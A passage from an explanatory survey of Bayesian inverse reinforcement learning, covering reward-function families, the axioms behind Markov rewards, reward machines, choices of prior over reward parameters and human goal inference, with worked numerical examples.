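where d is the distance between the feature lists of the two states and κ controls how fast the correlation fades. Suppose κ is 4, and we expect each reward to be 0 with a variance of 1. If we then learn that one state has a reward of −2, our best guess for a state at distance 0.5 becomes −1.21, and for a state at distance 1 it becomes −0.27. Far from anything we know about, the guess goes back to 0. Strictly speaking this excludes no reward function on a finite grid, but it makes sudden jumps between similar states very improbable. On such a grid the family is the same as one number per state-action pair, and all the generalisation comes from the prior.

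A reward function written as a program can express any rule that a computer can evaluate, and language models have made it practical to search for such programs. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) has a language model read recordings of expert and random behaviour and write Python functions that take a state and return a reward. The method keeps the functions that give high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to the others, shows the language model examples that each function gets wrong, and asks for an improved version. It then trains an agent on the best function, adds the agent's behaviour to the examples that should get low rewards, and repeats the process. On four tasks with simulated walking robots, agents trained on these rewards scored between 77% and 97% as much as agents trained on the true reward, though each task took about 2,000 calls to the language model.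 The method returns one program without a prior or posterior, so we can't tell how plausible the alternatives were.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) applies Bayesian inference to programs. Each program is a Python function that takes a description of a scene and returns goals, their order and constraints to respect while reaching them. For example, one program tells a robot to put the utensils in the pot upright, in order of size, and it also applies to a kitchen with different utensils. A vision-language model proposes programs after seeing one to three demonstrations. A planner then estimates how likely the demonstrated behaviour is under each program, and the vision-language model uses these estimates to propose better programs. In new scenes, this raised the success rate by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 after three, compared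 with systems that planned without inferring the intent in this way. Many programs fit the same demonstration, so the method needs a prior to choose between them.

Python can express almost any reward function. In practice, though, a program can refer only to what the state description includes, and the search can find only programs that the language model proposes.

### The reward hypothesis and its axioms

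All these families, except programs that specify an order of goals, give a reward that depends only on the current step, which researchers call a Markov reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton conjectured that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal, an idea known as the reward hypothesis. If this hypothesis is false, some agents have aims that no θ can represent, however large we make Θ.

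To test the hypothesis, we need to know what it means for a reward to express an aim. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards with sentences. Like a string of letters, a reward of 4.3 has no meaning in itself. A reward function gets its meaning from the preferences it represents, that is, from how it ranks different ways of behaving.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives five conditions that preferences must satisfy for a Markov reward to exist. The preferences are over lotteries (probability distributions) over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions.

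| Axiom | What it demands | An aim that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good | Refusing to rank justice against mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change their order | Maximising profit while keeping expected emissions under a cap |
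| Continuity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Accepting no risk of death, however small, for any gain |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before A and B multiplies the difference between them by γ | Wanting the second step to differ from the first |

The first four axioms come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. Preferences satisfy them exactly when there is a utility function u that gives each history a number and ranks lotteries by their average utility. We can then always define a reward for a step, as the utility of the history after the step minus the utility before it. But this reward may depend on the whole history. The fifth axiom removes that dependence. Write t·A for a lottery in which step t comes first and A follows. The axiom is equivalent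 to

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ (u(A) − u(B)).

The step t can raise or lower both utilities, but it can't change which of A and B is better unless γ is zero, in which case nothing after t matters. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a Markov reward r with u(t·h) = r(t) + γ u(h) for every step t and history h. They allow γ to differ from step to step. The tuple above has a constant γ, so it can express fewer aims than their theorem covers.

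Psychologists have found many ways in which people's choices break the axioms of expected utility. Bowling and colleagues reply that the axioms are about aims, and that people may pursue a consistent aim inconsistently. This is a reasonable defence of the hypothesis, but it doesn't help an observer much, who sees only the choices and has to decide which inconsistencies are in the aim itself and which come from how the person pursues it.

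A related difficulty is that an agent with a bonus for varying its actions can prefer a coin toss between two equally good actions to either of them, which seems to break Independence. Many methods for inferring rewards assume agents of this kind. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) avoids the conflict by applying the axiom only to chance in the environment and not to the agent's own random choices.

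### A task that no Markov reward captures

A woman has one drink in the morning and one in the evening, each either tea or coffee. She wants variety, so she is happy to have tea and coffee in either order, but not the same drink twice. The process has two states, morning and evening, which alternate regardless of what she drinks.

Under a Markov reward, each deterministic policy's value is the sum of a contribution from the morning drink and one from the evening drink. Let m_T and m_C be the morning contributions of tea and coffee, including discounting, and e_T and e_C the evening ones. The two varied policies are worth m_T + e_C and m_C + e_T, and the two monotonous ones are worth m_T + e_T and m_C + e_C. Both pairs have the same total, so the varied policies can't both be worth more than both monotonous ones. Therefore no Markov reward can capture this aim, whatever the discount factor.

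This is a version of an example by Abel, Dabney and colleagues in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They consider three ways of stating a task: as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of courses of events. For each, they prove that in some environments there are tasks that no Markov reward expresses. In another of their examples, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Both tasks break the fifth axiom, because the right action in one state depends on what the agent does in another.

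Another of their counterexamples is weaker. It requires a reward to distinguish two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues point out that these policies produce identical histories, so a preference between them is hardly about anything that happens.

Abel and colleagues tested how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small processes, most of them with four states and three actions, 200 sets at a time. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward that made exactly those policies optimal, and the proportion without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies are not a sample of what people want, so we can't infer from this how many human aims are inexpressible. But we can check any particular task with an efficient algorithm. Since the value of a fixed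 policy is linear in the reward, the task can be written as a list of linear inequalities, and the algorithm either finds a reward that satisfies them or establishes that there is none.

An observer who watches the woman drink tea every morning and coffee every evening can explain her behaviour with the wrong reward and not notice. A reward of 1 for tea in the morning or coffee in the evening, and 0 otherwise, makes her behaviour optimal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that the same construction works for any deterministic policy that depends only on the state. The error appears when circumstances change. If the café stops serving coffee in the evening, then under this reward she should keep drinking tea in the morning, but she will switch to coffee.

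### Risk, several aims at once, and values without a common measure

A bird needs five units of food to survive the night, and any more is useless. By chance it has found either nothing or four units so far today. It can now take one unit for certain or try for three units with a 50% chance of success. If it has four units, it should take the certain one, which brings the useful total to 5, while the gamble gives an average of 4.5. If it has nothing, it should gamble, because that gives an average of 1.5 units instead of 1. The best choice depends on how much the bird has already found. If the state doesn't include this amount, a reward that depends only on the current step can't account for the difference.

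Economists model risk aversion in the same way, with a utility that rises more and more slowly as the total grows. Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards can't express this. If two reward functions rank all conceivable courses of events in the same order, and γ is at least 0.5, then one return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. So none of the standard formulas for risk aversion corresponds to a Markov reward.

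They also study agents with several reward functions, such as one for speed and one for safety. If a single Markov reward ranks all policies as the combined aim does, so does a weighted sum of the separate rewards. A single Markov reward therefore generally can't express other ways of combining them, such as maximising the lowest reward, maximising the number that pass a threshold, or putting one strictly before another.

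Aims with a limit, like the emissions cap in the table of axioms, fail for a different reason. Suppose a firm may emit at most 10 tonnes on average. Plan A earns 1 and emits 10 tonnes, plan B earns 3 and emits 12, and plan C earns nothing and emits 4. The firm prefers A to B because B is over the limit. Choosing between A and C by coin toss gives average emissions of 7 tonnes and average earnings of 0.5, while choosing between B and C the same way gives 8 tonnes and 1.5. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the firm now prefers the one with B, and this reversal violates Independence.

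Giving safety strict priority violates the Continuity axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than every safe alternative. No finite penalty can represent this preference. If falling off a cliff has a reward of −1,000 and a path along the edge gains 5, the agent will take the path whenever the chance of falling is below 0.5%. Shakerinava and colleagues show that we can still use rewards without Continuity, but each reward is a list of numbers that the agent compares in order, looking at the second number only if the first ones are equal.

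This objection is less serious for a single finite process, which has finitely many deterministic policies. The nonzero differences in risk between them therefore have a minimum, and a large enough penalty will rank them all as strict priority does. Skalse and Abate's negative result also covers randomised policies, whose risks can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. The penalty has to grow as the differences in risk shrink, so a penalty that works on one map may be too small on the next.

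Some aims concern what an agent is able to do, rather than what it actually does. Skalse and Abate's example is always being able to return to the start. In a known environment, we can list the states from which return is impossible and penalise them. But the list depends on the transition probabilities, and no single reward function expresses the aim in every environment.

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) concludes that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely, because a utility function ranks everything on one scale. An agent could instead keep several scales and discard only the options that are worse on all of them. Spizzirri argues that this only postpones the problem, since the agent must eventually pick one of the remaining options,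 either by applying hidden weights or arbitrarily.

The argument depends on Berlin being right, which philosophers dispute, and it is stronger against some uses of the model than others. An observer who wants to predict a judge's sentences can fit a reward with weights on justice and mercy, and the predictions may be good even if the judge has no such weights. It is a larger step to treat the fitted weights as the judge's own view of how much mercy is worth. A small improvement to one option can help distinguish a tie from an inability to compare. If two options are exactly equal, the improvement should settle the matter, but someone who can't compare two careers will usually still be torn after a small pay rise in one. Choices between options a person can't compare may still look much like close decisions made with some randomness.

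### Enlarging the state

The usual reply to the counterexamples is that the state included too little information. If we add the last drink to the state, the woman's aim becomes a Markov reward of 1 for having a different drink this time. If we add the amount of food eaten so far, capped at five units, the bird's reward is the increase in that amount. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) generalizes the second idea by adding a running total, called the stock, to the state. Abel and Ho note that this also covers aims such as keeping a total within a range.

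The reply works for aims that break only the fifth axiom. Such aims satisfy the first four, so each history has a utility, and a state that contains enough of the history makes the reward Markov. The reply doesn't help with the firm's emissions cap, strict priority for safety or values without a common measure, because those aims break axioms that apply to the histories themselves.

Including part of the past in the state also requires more states, twice as many in the drinks example and six times as many in the bird example. If we don't know which part of the past matters, we may have to include all of it, and with four actions there are more than a million possible sequences of ten steps. An agent whose state includes its whole past never returns to the same state, so the observer can't combine evidence from different occasions. Abel and Ho compare eleven languages for describing goals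 and rate eight of them as more expressive than Markov rewards, but Markov rewards are still attractive because they make planning easy.

A reward machine lets the reward depend on a limited summary of the agent's history. It consists of a few nodes, each representing a stage of the task, and rules for moving between them when the agent encounters certain labelled places. To reward a robot for bringing coffee to an office, we need a node for "no coffee yet", one for "carrying coffee" and one for "finished". The reward depends on the current node and the label of the place the robot enters. If we pair each state with each node, we get an ordinary Markov decision process with |S| times the number of nodes as its number of states.

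Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer such machines from behaviour. For each action, they record the state, the action and what the agent had encountered before it. For each candidate machine, they build the paired process, compute the optimal action values and apply Bayes' rule as in the ordinary case. The number of candidates grows fast because a machine with n nodes and m labels needs a next node and a reward for each of the nm combinations of node and label. Three nodes, three labels and two possible rewards allow about ten million machines. Averaging over machines has no clear meaning, so they search for the single most probable one.

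The method was tested on three small grids. In one, delivering weak coffee to the office earns a reward of 1 and delivering strong coffee earns 2. The expert made occasional mistakes and earned 1.37 on average, while an agent that optimised the inferred reward machine earned 2. On another grid, the agent earned 0.68 and the expert 0.55. On the third, both earned 1. The method requires the number of nodes and the possible reward values in advance, which is a strong requirement when the expert's aims are in question.

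*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) studies how an observer can recover a reward machine from an agent's behaviour, using tasks such as a robot patrolling four rooms in a fixed order on a 4 by 4 grid. If the agent acts differently in the same state after two different histories, those histories must have led to different nodes of the machine. Enough comparisons of this kind determine a machine that produces the same behaviour. The follow-up, *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), considers an observer who doesn't know the labels either. Histories of length |S| × u² are then sufficient, where u is the largest number of nodes the machine could have. For a 4 by 4 grid and at most four nodes, this is 256 steps. The proof assumes that the observer knows the agent's exact action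 probabilities after every history up to this length, but real data give only estimates of them. Shorter histories may be enough in practice.

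## Priors over reward parameters

A family of reward functions specifies which rewards an agent could have, and the prior specifies how plausible each one is. If an observer considers only two mud penalties, θ = 0.5 and θ = 3, and gives them prior probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the observer thinks the lower penalty is a little more than twice as likely as the higher one. If θ can take any value in a range, the prior is a density, and the probability of an interval is the area under the density over that interval. If a value has prior probability zero, its probability stays zero whatever the agent does.

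### Belief, population or penalty

Most authors treat the prior as a state of belief. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) defines the prior probability of a set of reward functions as the observer's belief that the agent's reward function is in that set. Two observers with different experience can then have different priors about the same walker without either making a mistake.

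A prior can also describe a population. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert's reward function was drawn from a known distribution. The host in the fruit example based a prior on friends, about three in ten of whom preferred apples. A survey can show that such a prior is wrong. The observer also has to decide which population to place the agent in. A walker on a mountain path is both a member of the public and a hiker, and hikers probably mind mud less than most people.

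Someone who wants only a single best reward can treat the prior as a penalty. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | D) = log p(D | θ) + log p(θ) + constant.

Reward parameters with a low prior probability have to fit the observed behaviour better than those with a high prior to reach the same posterior probability. The prior therefore acts as a penalty, which is good if it leads to useful answers, even if it doesn't reflect how common different rewards are.

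The arithmetic is the same in all three cases, but the result means something different in each. Suppose the posterior probability that a walker dislikes mud is 0.9. If the prior describes a population, nine in ten of the walkers who behave like this dislike mud. If it describes a belief, 0.9 is the observer's confidence that this particular walker dislikes mud. If it is only a penalty, the number just helps to rank the explanations.

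### Independent priors for each state

With one reward per state, the simplest prior treats the rewards as independent and gives each the same distribution. Ramachandran and Amir justify this by the principle of maximum entropy, which tells us to choose the most spread-out distribution that fits what we know. They propose the four distributions below. (Their printed Laplace and Beta densities don't integrate to one, so the table uses corrected constants.)

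| Prior | Density of a state's reward r | Shape | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 / (2Rmax), for r from −Rmax to Rmax | Flat | The observer knows only the range |
| Gaussian | exp(−r² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) | Bell around 0 | Most states have small rewards |
| Laplace | exp(−\|r\| / b) / (2b) | Sharp peak at 0, long tails | Most states hardly matter, but a few matter a lot |
| Beta | 1 / (π√(r(Rmax − r))), for r between 0 and Rmax | U-shaped | Planning tasks with goal states |

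The Gaussian and Laplace priors differ most near zero and far from it. If both have a standard deviation of 1, a reward has an 8% probability of being within 0.1 of zero under the Gaussian and 13% under the Laplace. The probability that it is more than 3 away from zero is 0.3% under the Gaussian and 1.4% under the Laplace.

Ramachandran and Amir recommend the Beta prior when most states have low rewards and a few goal states have high ones. But the density in the table is symmetric, so high rewards are as probable as low ones. About 20% of states get a reward in the top tenth of the range, or about 13 goals on a 64-cell grid. Changing the parameters from one half each to 0.1 and 0.9 gives a mean of a tenth of Rmax and matches their description better.

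They also suggest a flat prior over all real numbers for observers who don't want to choose Rmax. Such a prior is called improper because its total probability is infinite, and it can leave the observer without a posterior. Suppose a walker takes the long way round the mud. Every large penalty for mud explains this almost perfectly, so the products of prior and likelihood add up to infinity and the observer can't divide by their sum.

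A prior can be useful even if it doesn't match the way the rewards arose. In their main experiment, Ramachandran and Amir drew rewards from Gaussian distributions for random processes with 10 to 1,000 states, but inferred them with a uniform prior. They observed two imperfect agents, one that had stopped learning before it found the best policy and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The inferred rewards and the resulting policies were still substantially better than those from Ng and Russell's method. The two methods also differ in how they model behaviour, so we can't attribute the improvement to the prior alone.

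### Correlated rewards in an adventure game

Independent priors don't account for the similarity between states. Ramachandran and Amir model an adventure game in which an agent explores a dungeon, looking for treasure and avoiding guards and traps. They describe each state by yes-or-no features, such as whether the agent has the key and whether the door is locked. Two states are neighbours if they differ in one feature. Neighbours often have similar rewards, since picking up the treasure is worth the same whether or not the door is locked.

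To express this, they use a prior from the physics of magnets, the Ising model:

p(R) = (1/Z) exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s)).

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbours and the second over all states. The constant Z makes the total probability one, which requires the rewards to be bounded. J controls how strongly neighbours influence each other, and H shifts all rewards up or down. With the signs as written, J must be negative to favour agreement between neighbours. For example, suppose two neighbours can each have a reward of 1 or −1, with H = 0 and J = −0.5. Each combination in which they agree has a weight of exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65, and each in which they disagree has a weight of exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61, so they agree with probability 0.73.

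Ramachandran and Amir generated games by filling dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge, then inferred the rewards under Ising, uniform and Gaussian priors. The Ising prior gave significantly more accurate rewards than the other two. The test was fair because the games weren't generated from the Ising prior. But they measured the distance from the true rewards, and a more accurate reward doesn't always lead to better decisions.

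### Why a Laplace prior acts as a penalty

Ng and Russell's widest-margin heuristic favours large rewards, because doubling every reward doubles the gap between the expert's action and the alternatives in every state. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list two remedies, a limit Rmax on the rewards and a penalty on their total size. The method then maximises

Σ g(s) − λ Σ |R(s)|,

where g(s) is the gap in state s and λ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes the rewards of most states to zero, and a larger λ gives a simpler reward function, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains.

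The logarithm of a Laplace prior is −(1/b) Σ |R(s)| plus a constant, which is the same penalty. The likelihood supplies the gaps. Suppose that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, so it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*), that there are two actions in each state, and that we see the expert's choice in every state once. The logarithm of the probability of the expert's choice in state s is

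−log(1 + exp(−β g(s))) ≈ −log 2 + β g(s) / 2,

where the approximation holds for small gaps. Adding the prior and dividing by β/2 gives Ng and Russell's objective with λ = 2 / (βb). A narrower prior (a smaller b) therefore means a stronger penalty, and the limit Rmax amounts to a prior probability of zero outside the range.

According to Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, the two methods are equivalent, but in the derivation above they match only approximately. This is because widening a gap can increase the log-probability of a choice by at most log 2, or about 0.69, whereas Ng and Russell's objective keeps growing with the gap until a reward reaches its limit.

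The Laplace prior produces exact zeros in the most probable rewards, and the Gaussian prior does not, because they penalize small rewards differently. Moving a reward away from zero lowers the log prior by 1/b per unit under the Laplace prior, so the most probable value stays at zero unless the evidence raises the log-likelihood by more than that. Under the Gaussian prior, the log prior falls by r² / 2σ², which is negligible near zero, so even weak evidence moves the reward a little. But a random draw from a Laplace prior is practically never exactly zero, so an observer who believes that most states have a reward of exactly zero needs a prior that gives zero itself a positive probability.

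### Learning the prior from several agents

An observer who watches many agents can also learn from their behaviour which prior is appropriate. Suppose a group of walkers comes from one of two equally likely towns. In the first town 90% of people mind mud, and in the second 10% do. The probability that the first walker minds mud is 0.5. If we learn that this walker does, the probability that the group comes from the first town rises to 0.9, and the probability that the next walker minds mud rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The probability for the next walker would stay at 0.5 if we treated the walkers as unrelated, and would be 1 if we assumed that they all had the same reward function.

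In a hierarchical prior, each agent's reward is drawn from one distribution, and a second distribution, called a hyperprior, describes our uncertainty about the first. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) uses hierarchical priors both for several experts who perform the same task in their own ways and for one expert who performs several tasks.

Each reward function has a Dirichlet prior, a distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that add up to one. This rules out negative rewards but hardly restricts behaviour. In the mud example, the rewards of Start, Mud, Path 1, Path 2, Goal and End are 0, −1, 0, 0, 10 and 0. Adding 1 to each changes no choice, and dividing by the new total of 15 gives 1/15, 0, 1/15, 1/15, 11/15 and 1/15. The division makes all values smaller, but a larger β can compensate. Fixing the total therefore separates the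 size of the rewards from the agent's reliability.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested the hierarchical prior on random processes, with 50 steps of behaviour for each task. With 20 tasks, a simpler Bayesian method that assumed a single reward function for all tasks found better policies than the demonstrators had used. The hierarchical method did clearly better than both, and its advantage grew with the number of tasks, while the simpler method slowly got worse. These conditions favoured the hierarchical method because the rewards came from the kind of model it assumes, and real experts may not vary so regularly.

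### Groups of unknown number

Agents may fall into distinct groups instead of varying around a common average, and even a single person may use more than one reward function. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) describes people sorting onions on a conveyor. Sometimes they pick up a few onions and inspect them, and sometimes they just roll the onions to see more of the surface, which is faster but less accurate.

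An observer usually doesn't know how many groups there are. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) addresses this with a Dirichlet process mixture, a prior over all ways of dividing the recorded walks into groups. After M walks, the next one belongs to an existing group of n walks with probability n / (α + M). With probability α / (α + M) it starts a new group, whose reward is drawn from a base prior such as a Gaussian. Suppose α is 1 and there are ten recorded walks, six by walkers who minded mud and four by walkers who shared a different reward function. The next walk then belongs to the first group with probability 6/11, to the second with probability 4/11 and to a new one with probability 1/11.

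This prior still includes an assumption about the number of groups. With α = 1, the expected number is about three for 10 walks and about five for 100, and it increases with α.

Choi and Kim tested the method on a simulated three-lane road, using records from three drivers with different rewards. They measured how much return under a driver's true reward an agent would lose by following the inferred reward instead.

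| Method | Average loss | Groups found | Loss on a new drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate inference for each drive | 0.52 | – | 0.41 |
| Earlier clustering method, at most 3 groups | 4.53 | 2.2 | 4.14 |
| Earlier clustering method, at most 6 groups | 0.89 | 3.1 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform base prior | 0.35 | 3.3 | 0.32 |
| Dirichlet process, Gaussian base prior | 0.36 | 3.1 | 0.30 |

The earlier method did worst when its limit on the number of groups equaled the true number, because it often merged two drivers and couldn't undo the mistake. The choice of base prior made almost no difference. On a small grid with few recorded walks, grouping was no better than separate inference, because the walks gave too little evidence to tell which belonged together.

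Choi and Kim assume that the reward stays the same throughout a walk. Michini and How, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same kind of prior to single actions. Each group of actions has a subgoal, which is a state with a positive reward when all other states have none. This can explain a trip that ends where it began, such as a patrol, which is hard to explain with one simple goal. To save computation, they consider only subgoals that the agent visited. They solve the process only once for each visited state, but they can't identify the goal of someone who turned back before reaching it. Their prior also ignores the order of the actions, so an agent that changes its goal once is as probable as one that keeps switching back and forth.

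### Joint priors on reward and behaviour

The observer may be unsure how reliable the agent is (β) as well as what it values. Suppose a walker takes the short way through the mud on one day in ten. A mud penalty of 3 with β = 1.2 fits this behavior as well as a penalty of 1.5 with β = 4.1. An observer who fixes β in advance therefore largely determines the mud penalty they will infer.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis instead use a joint prior on the reward and the policy,

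p(R, π) = p(R) p(π | R).

One approach assumes Boltzmann-rational agents, so the reward and β together determine the policy. It gives β a gamma distribution, a flexible family over positive numbers. An observer can also put a prior on the discount factor or the transition probabilities instead of assuming they are known.

In their other paper, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf object that the Boltzmann formula is awkward and hard to justify. They find it more natural to state how much return the agent is likely to lose by acting imperfectly. In this version, the observer first infers the policy from the behaviour and then asks which rewards would make it nearly optimal. Suppose a walker always takes the short way, and we are sure that the walker loses less than 0.09 in return by doing so. The loss is 0.9θ − 0.81 when the mud cost θ is above 0.9, so θ must be less than 1. If we are unsure about the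 size of the loss, we put a prior on it and average over the resulting ranges of θ.

In a process with five states and long demonstrations, this method consistently beat an agent that simply imitated the expert. It needed far fewer samples than the method based on the Boltzmann formula, though each sample took longer to compute. The method also requires a prior over policies, so part of the difficulty shifts to choosing that prior.

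### What people assume about goals

People infer goals from very little behaviour, so they must make strong assumptions about which goals are likely. To identify these assumptions, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 people 99 short animations of a dot moving through a maze. The maze was a 17-by-9 grid with three possible goals, A, B and C, and a wall that had a gap in some versions. Each animation stopped before the dot reached a goal, and people rated how likely each goal was.

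Baker and colleagues computed the ratings that an ideal observer would give under three priors. In the simplest, the agent keeps one goal throughout. In the second, the goal can change after any step with a fixed probability. In the third, the agent may need to make one stop on the way to its goal. They also tested a rule of thumb that considers only the agent's latest move. All four models used the Boltzmann formula for the agent's choices.

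In a second experiment, which used 95 animations, 16 other people saw longer paths and rated which goal the agent had in mind at an earlier point. The table gives the correlation between people's average ratings and the predictions.

| Assumption about goals | Goal now | Goal at an earlier point |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Fixed goal with a possible stop | 0.93 | 0.58 |
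| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The prior with changing goals fitted best in both experiments, though only slightly better than the rule of thumb. The two differed most clearly in animations where the agent went round the wall instead of through the gap, and its latest moves fitted A and B equally well. People rated A almost twice as likely as B, because an agent heading for B would have used the gap. The rule of thumb gave the two goals nearly equal ratings.

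The prior also affects how rational the agent seems. When the prior assumed one fixed goal, the predictions fitted best at β = 0.5, because only random error could explain a detour. When it allowed the goal to change, the best value in the first experiment was 2. If the prior leaves out an agent's real reasons, the agent's behaviour looks more erratic than it is.

People didn't seem to use the same prior in every situation. The best-fitting probability that the goal would change at each step was 0.25 in the first experiment and 0.65 in the second. Baker and colleagues suggest that asking people about the past may have led them to expect changes. These numbers describe what observers expect in an artificial task, not how often real agents change their goals.

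### Hypotheses from a language model

The experimenters in these studies listed the possible goals by hand, which is impractical for everyday situations. Since 2025, researchers have used language models to propose the goals. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to read a story, list a few possible goals and beliefs for a character, and estimate the probabilities that Bayes' rule requires. The program discards unlikely hypotheses and, if the answer remains too uncertain, considers more kinds of mental state or earlier parts of the story.

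On five benchmarks of questions about what characters want and believe, this method answered 81% of questions correctly on average. GPT-4o, the OpenAI language model it uses, answered 63% when asked directly. A version in which people specified the kinds of mental state to consider reached 83%. Zhang and colleagues report that the language model sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses and estimates likelihoods poorly when several hypotheses are similar. The stopping rule can also fail, because the program stops when confidence in its answer is high enough, and a short list of hypotheses can produce high confidence by omitting the true one.

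Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, asked GPT-4o for 20 hypotheses about a person's taste in food, with a prior probability for each. For their main results they used equal probabilities instead. In one test, a person walks past a Chinese restaurant towards a Japanese one, finds it closed and goes back to eat Chinese food. The method gave a posterior probability of 48% to the hypothesis that the person likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. When GPT-4o estimated the posterior directly, it gave this hypothesis 1%.

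Giving every hypothesis the same prior probability can still favour one preference if the list describes it more than once. In another test, the hypotheses were about the favourite food of a colleague called Alice. One was that she loves comfort food, another was that she prefers simple home cooking and enjoys comfort food classics, and a third was about Thai food. With a probability of 5% each, comfort food starts at 10% and Thai food at 5%, only because the language model described comfort food twice. Some of the hypotheses can also be true together, such as a love of Thai food and a love of spicy food, but Bayes' rule as used here requires that exactly one is true. Gelpí and colleagues warn that a language model may propose biased or stereotyped hypotheses, and that different ideas of what belongs on the list can lead to drastically different conclusions.

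### No prior is neutral

The same problem arises when θ is a number. Suppose all we know about the mud cost is that it lies between 0.1 and 10. The short way is optimal if θ is below 0.9. If we spread the probability evenly over θ, the probability that the short way is optimal is

(0.9 − 0.1) / (10 − 0.1) = 0.08.

We could instead spread it evenly over log θ, so that doubling the cost is an equally large step whether we start from 1 or from 5. The probability is then

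(log 0.9 − log 0.1) / (log 10 − log 0.1) = 0.48.

One prior implies that almost every walker should go round the mud and the other that about half should, although both look like statements of ignorance.

The reason is that a density changes when we change the parameter. If φ is another way to express θ, then p(φ) = p(θ) |dθ/dφ|. The last factor is constant only if φ is a linear function of θ, so a prior that is flat in θ is not flat in log θ, θ² or 1/θ. The two probabilities also depend on the range, and fall to 0.8% and 32% if we raise the upper limit from 10 to 100.

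If we tried to avoid this by giving each route a probability of one half of being optimal, the prior would depend on the map. On another map the best route might change at θ = 2, and we would have to believe something different about the same walker's dislike of mud.

A flat prior over many parameters can be very informative about their combination. If each of the 16,384 cells in Abbeel and Ng's grid has an independent reward, uniform between −1 and 1, the prior favors no value in that range for any single cell. But positive and negative rewards nearly cancel out over the whole grid, so the prior gives a probability of about 97% that the average reward is within 0.01 of zero.

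How much the choice of prior matters depends on the problem. In Choi and Kim's driving test, uniform and Gaussian base priors gave nearly the same results. More data often reduces the prior's influence, but that influence remains for differences between rewards that never show in behaviour.

### Simulating behaviour from the prior

A density over reward parameters is harder to judge than the behaviour it implies, so an observer should simulate some behaviour before using the prior. To do this, we draw a value of θ from the prior, solve the process for that reward, generate a walk with the behaviour model, and repeat this many times. If the simulated walks look nothing like what we expect from real walkers, we should change the prior. For Boltzmann-rational walkers with β = 1, 13% of simulated walks take the short way if the prior is uniform in θ, and 39% do if it is uniform in log θ. Someone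 who has often seen people wade through mud would probably choose the second prior.

Simulation can also reveal assumptions that are hard to see in the formula. Suppose we give Mud, Path 1, Path 2 and Goal independent rewards, uniform between 0 and 1, and give End a reward of 0. Although this prior treats mud and dry ground alike, 79% of optimal walkers take the long way, because every step has a positive reward and they gain by delaying the end of the walk. With rewards between −1 and 0, every step has a negative reward, so 79% take the short way. The split is even only when the range is symmetric around zero, such as −1 to 1.

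The observer should base the simulated walks on general knowledge of walkers, not on the walks to be analysed. Adjusting the prior until it reproduces those walks would use the same evidence twice and make the posterior too narrow. If two priors produce plausible behaviour, the observer can run the inference with each and compare the conclusions.

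## From observed actions to a posterior

To update a prior, the observer needs the likelihood of the observed actions under each value of θ. Computing this likelihood requires a behaviour model as well as the reward function. Solving the process for R_θ gives the optimal action values Q*, which measure how good each action is, and the behaviour model converts these values into the probability that the agent takes each action.

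In the simplest behaviour model, the agent always takes its best action. Under this model, a walker can go round the mud on Monday and through it on Tuesday only if the mud cost is exactly 0.9. If the prior gives this single value zero probability, p(D) is zero and the posterior is undefined, so a useful model has to allow for mistakes.

### Boltzmann-rational agents

Ramachandran and Amir assumed an agent that takes action a in state s with probability

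p(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. We call such an agent Boltzmann-rational, after a formula of the same shape for the energy of particles in physics. This has become the standard behaviour model in Bayesian IRL.

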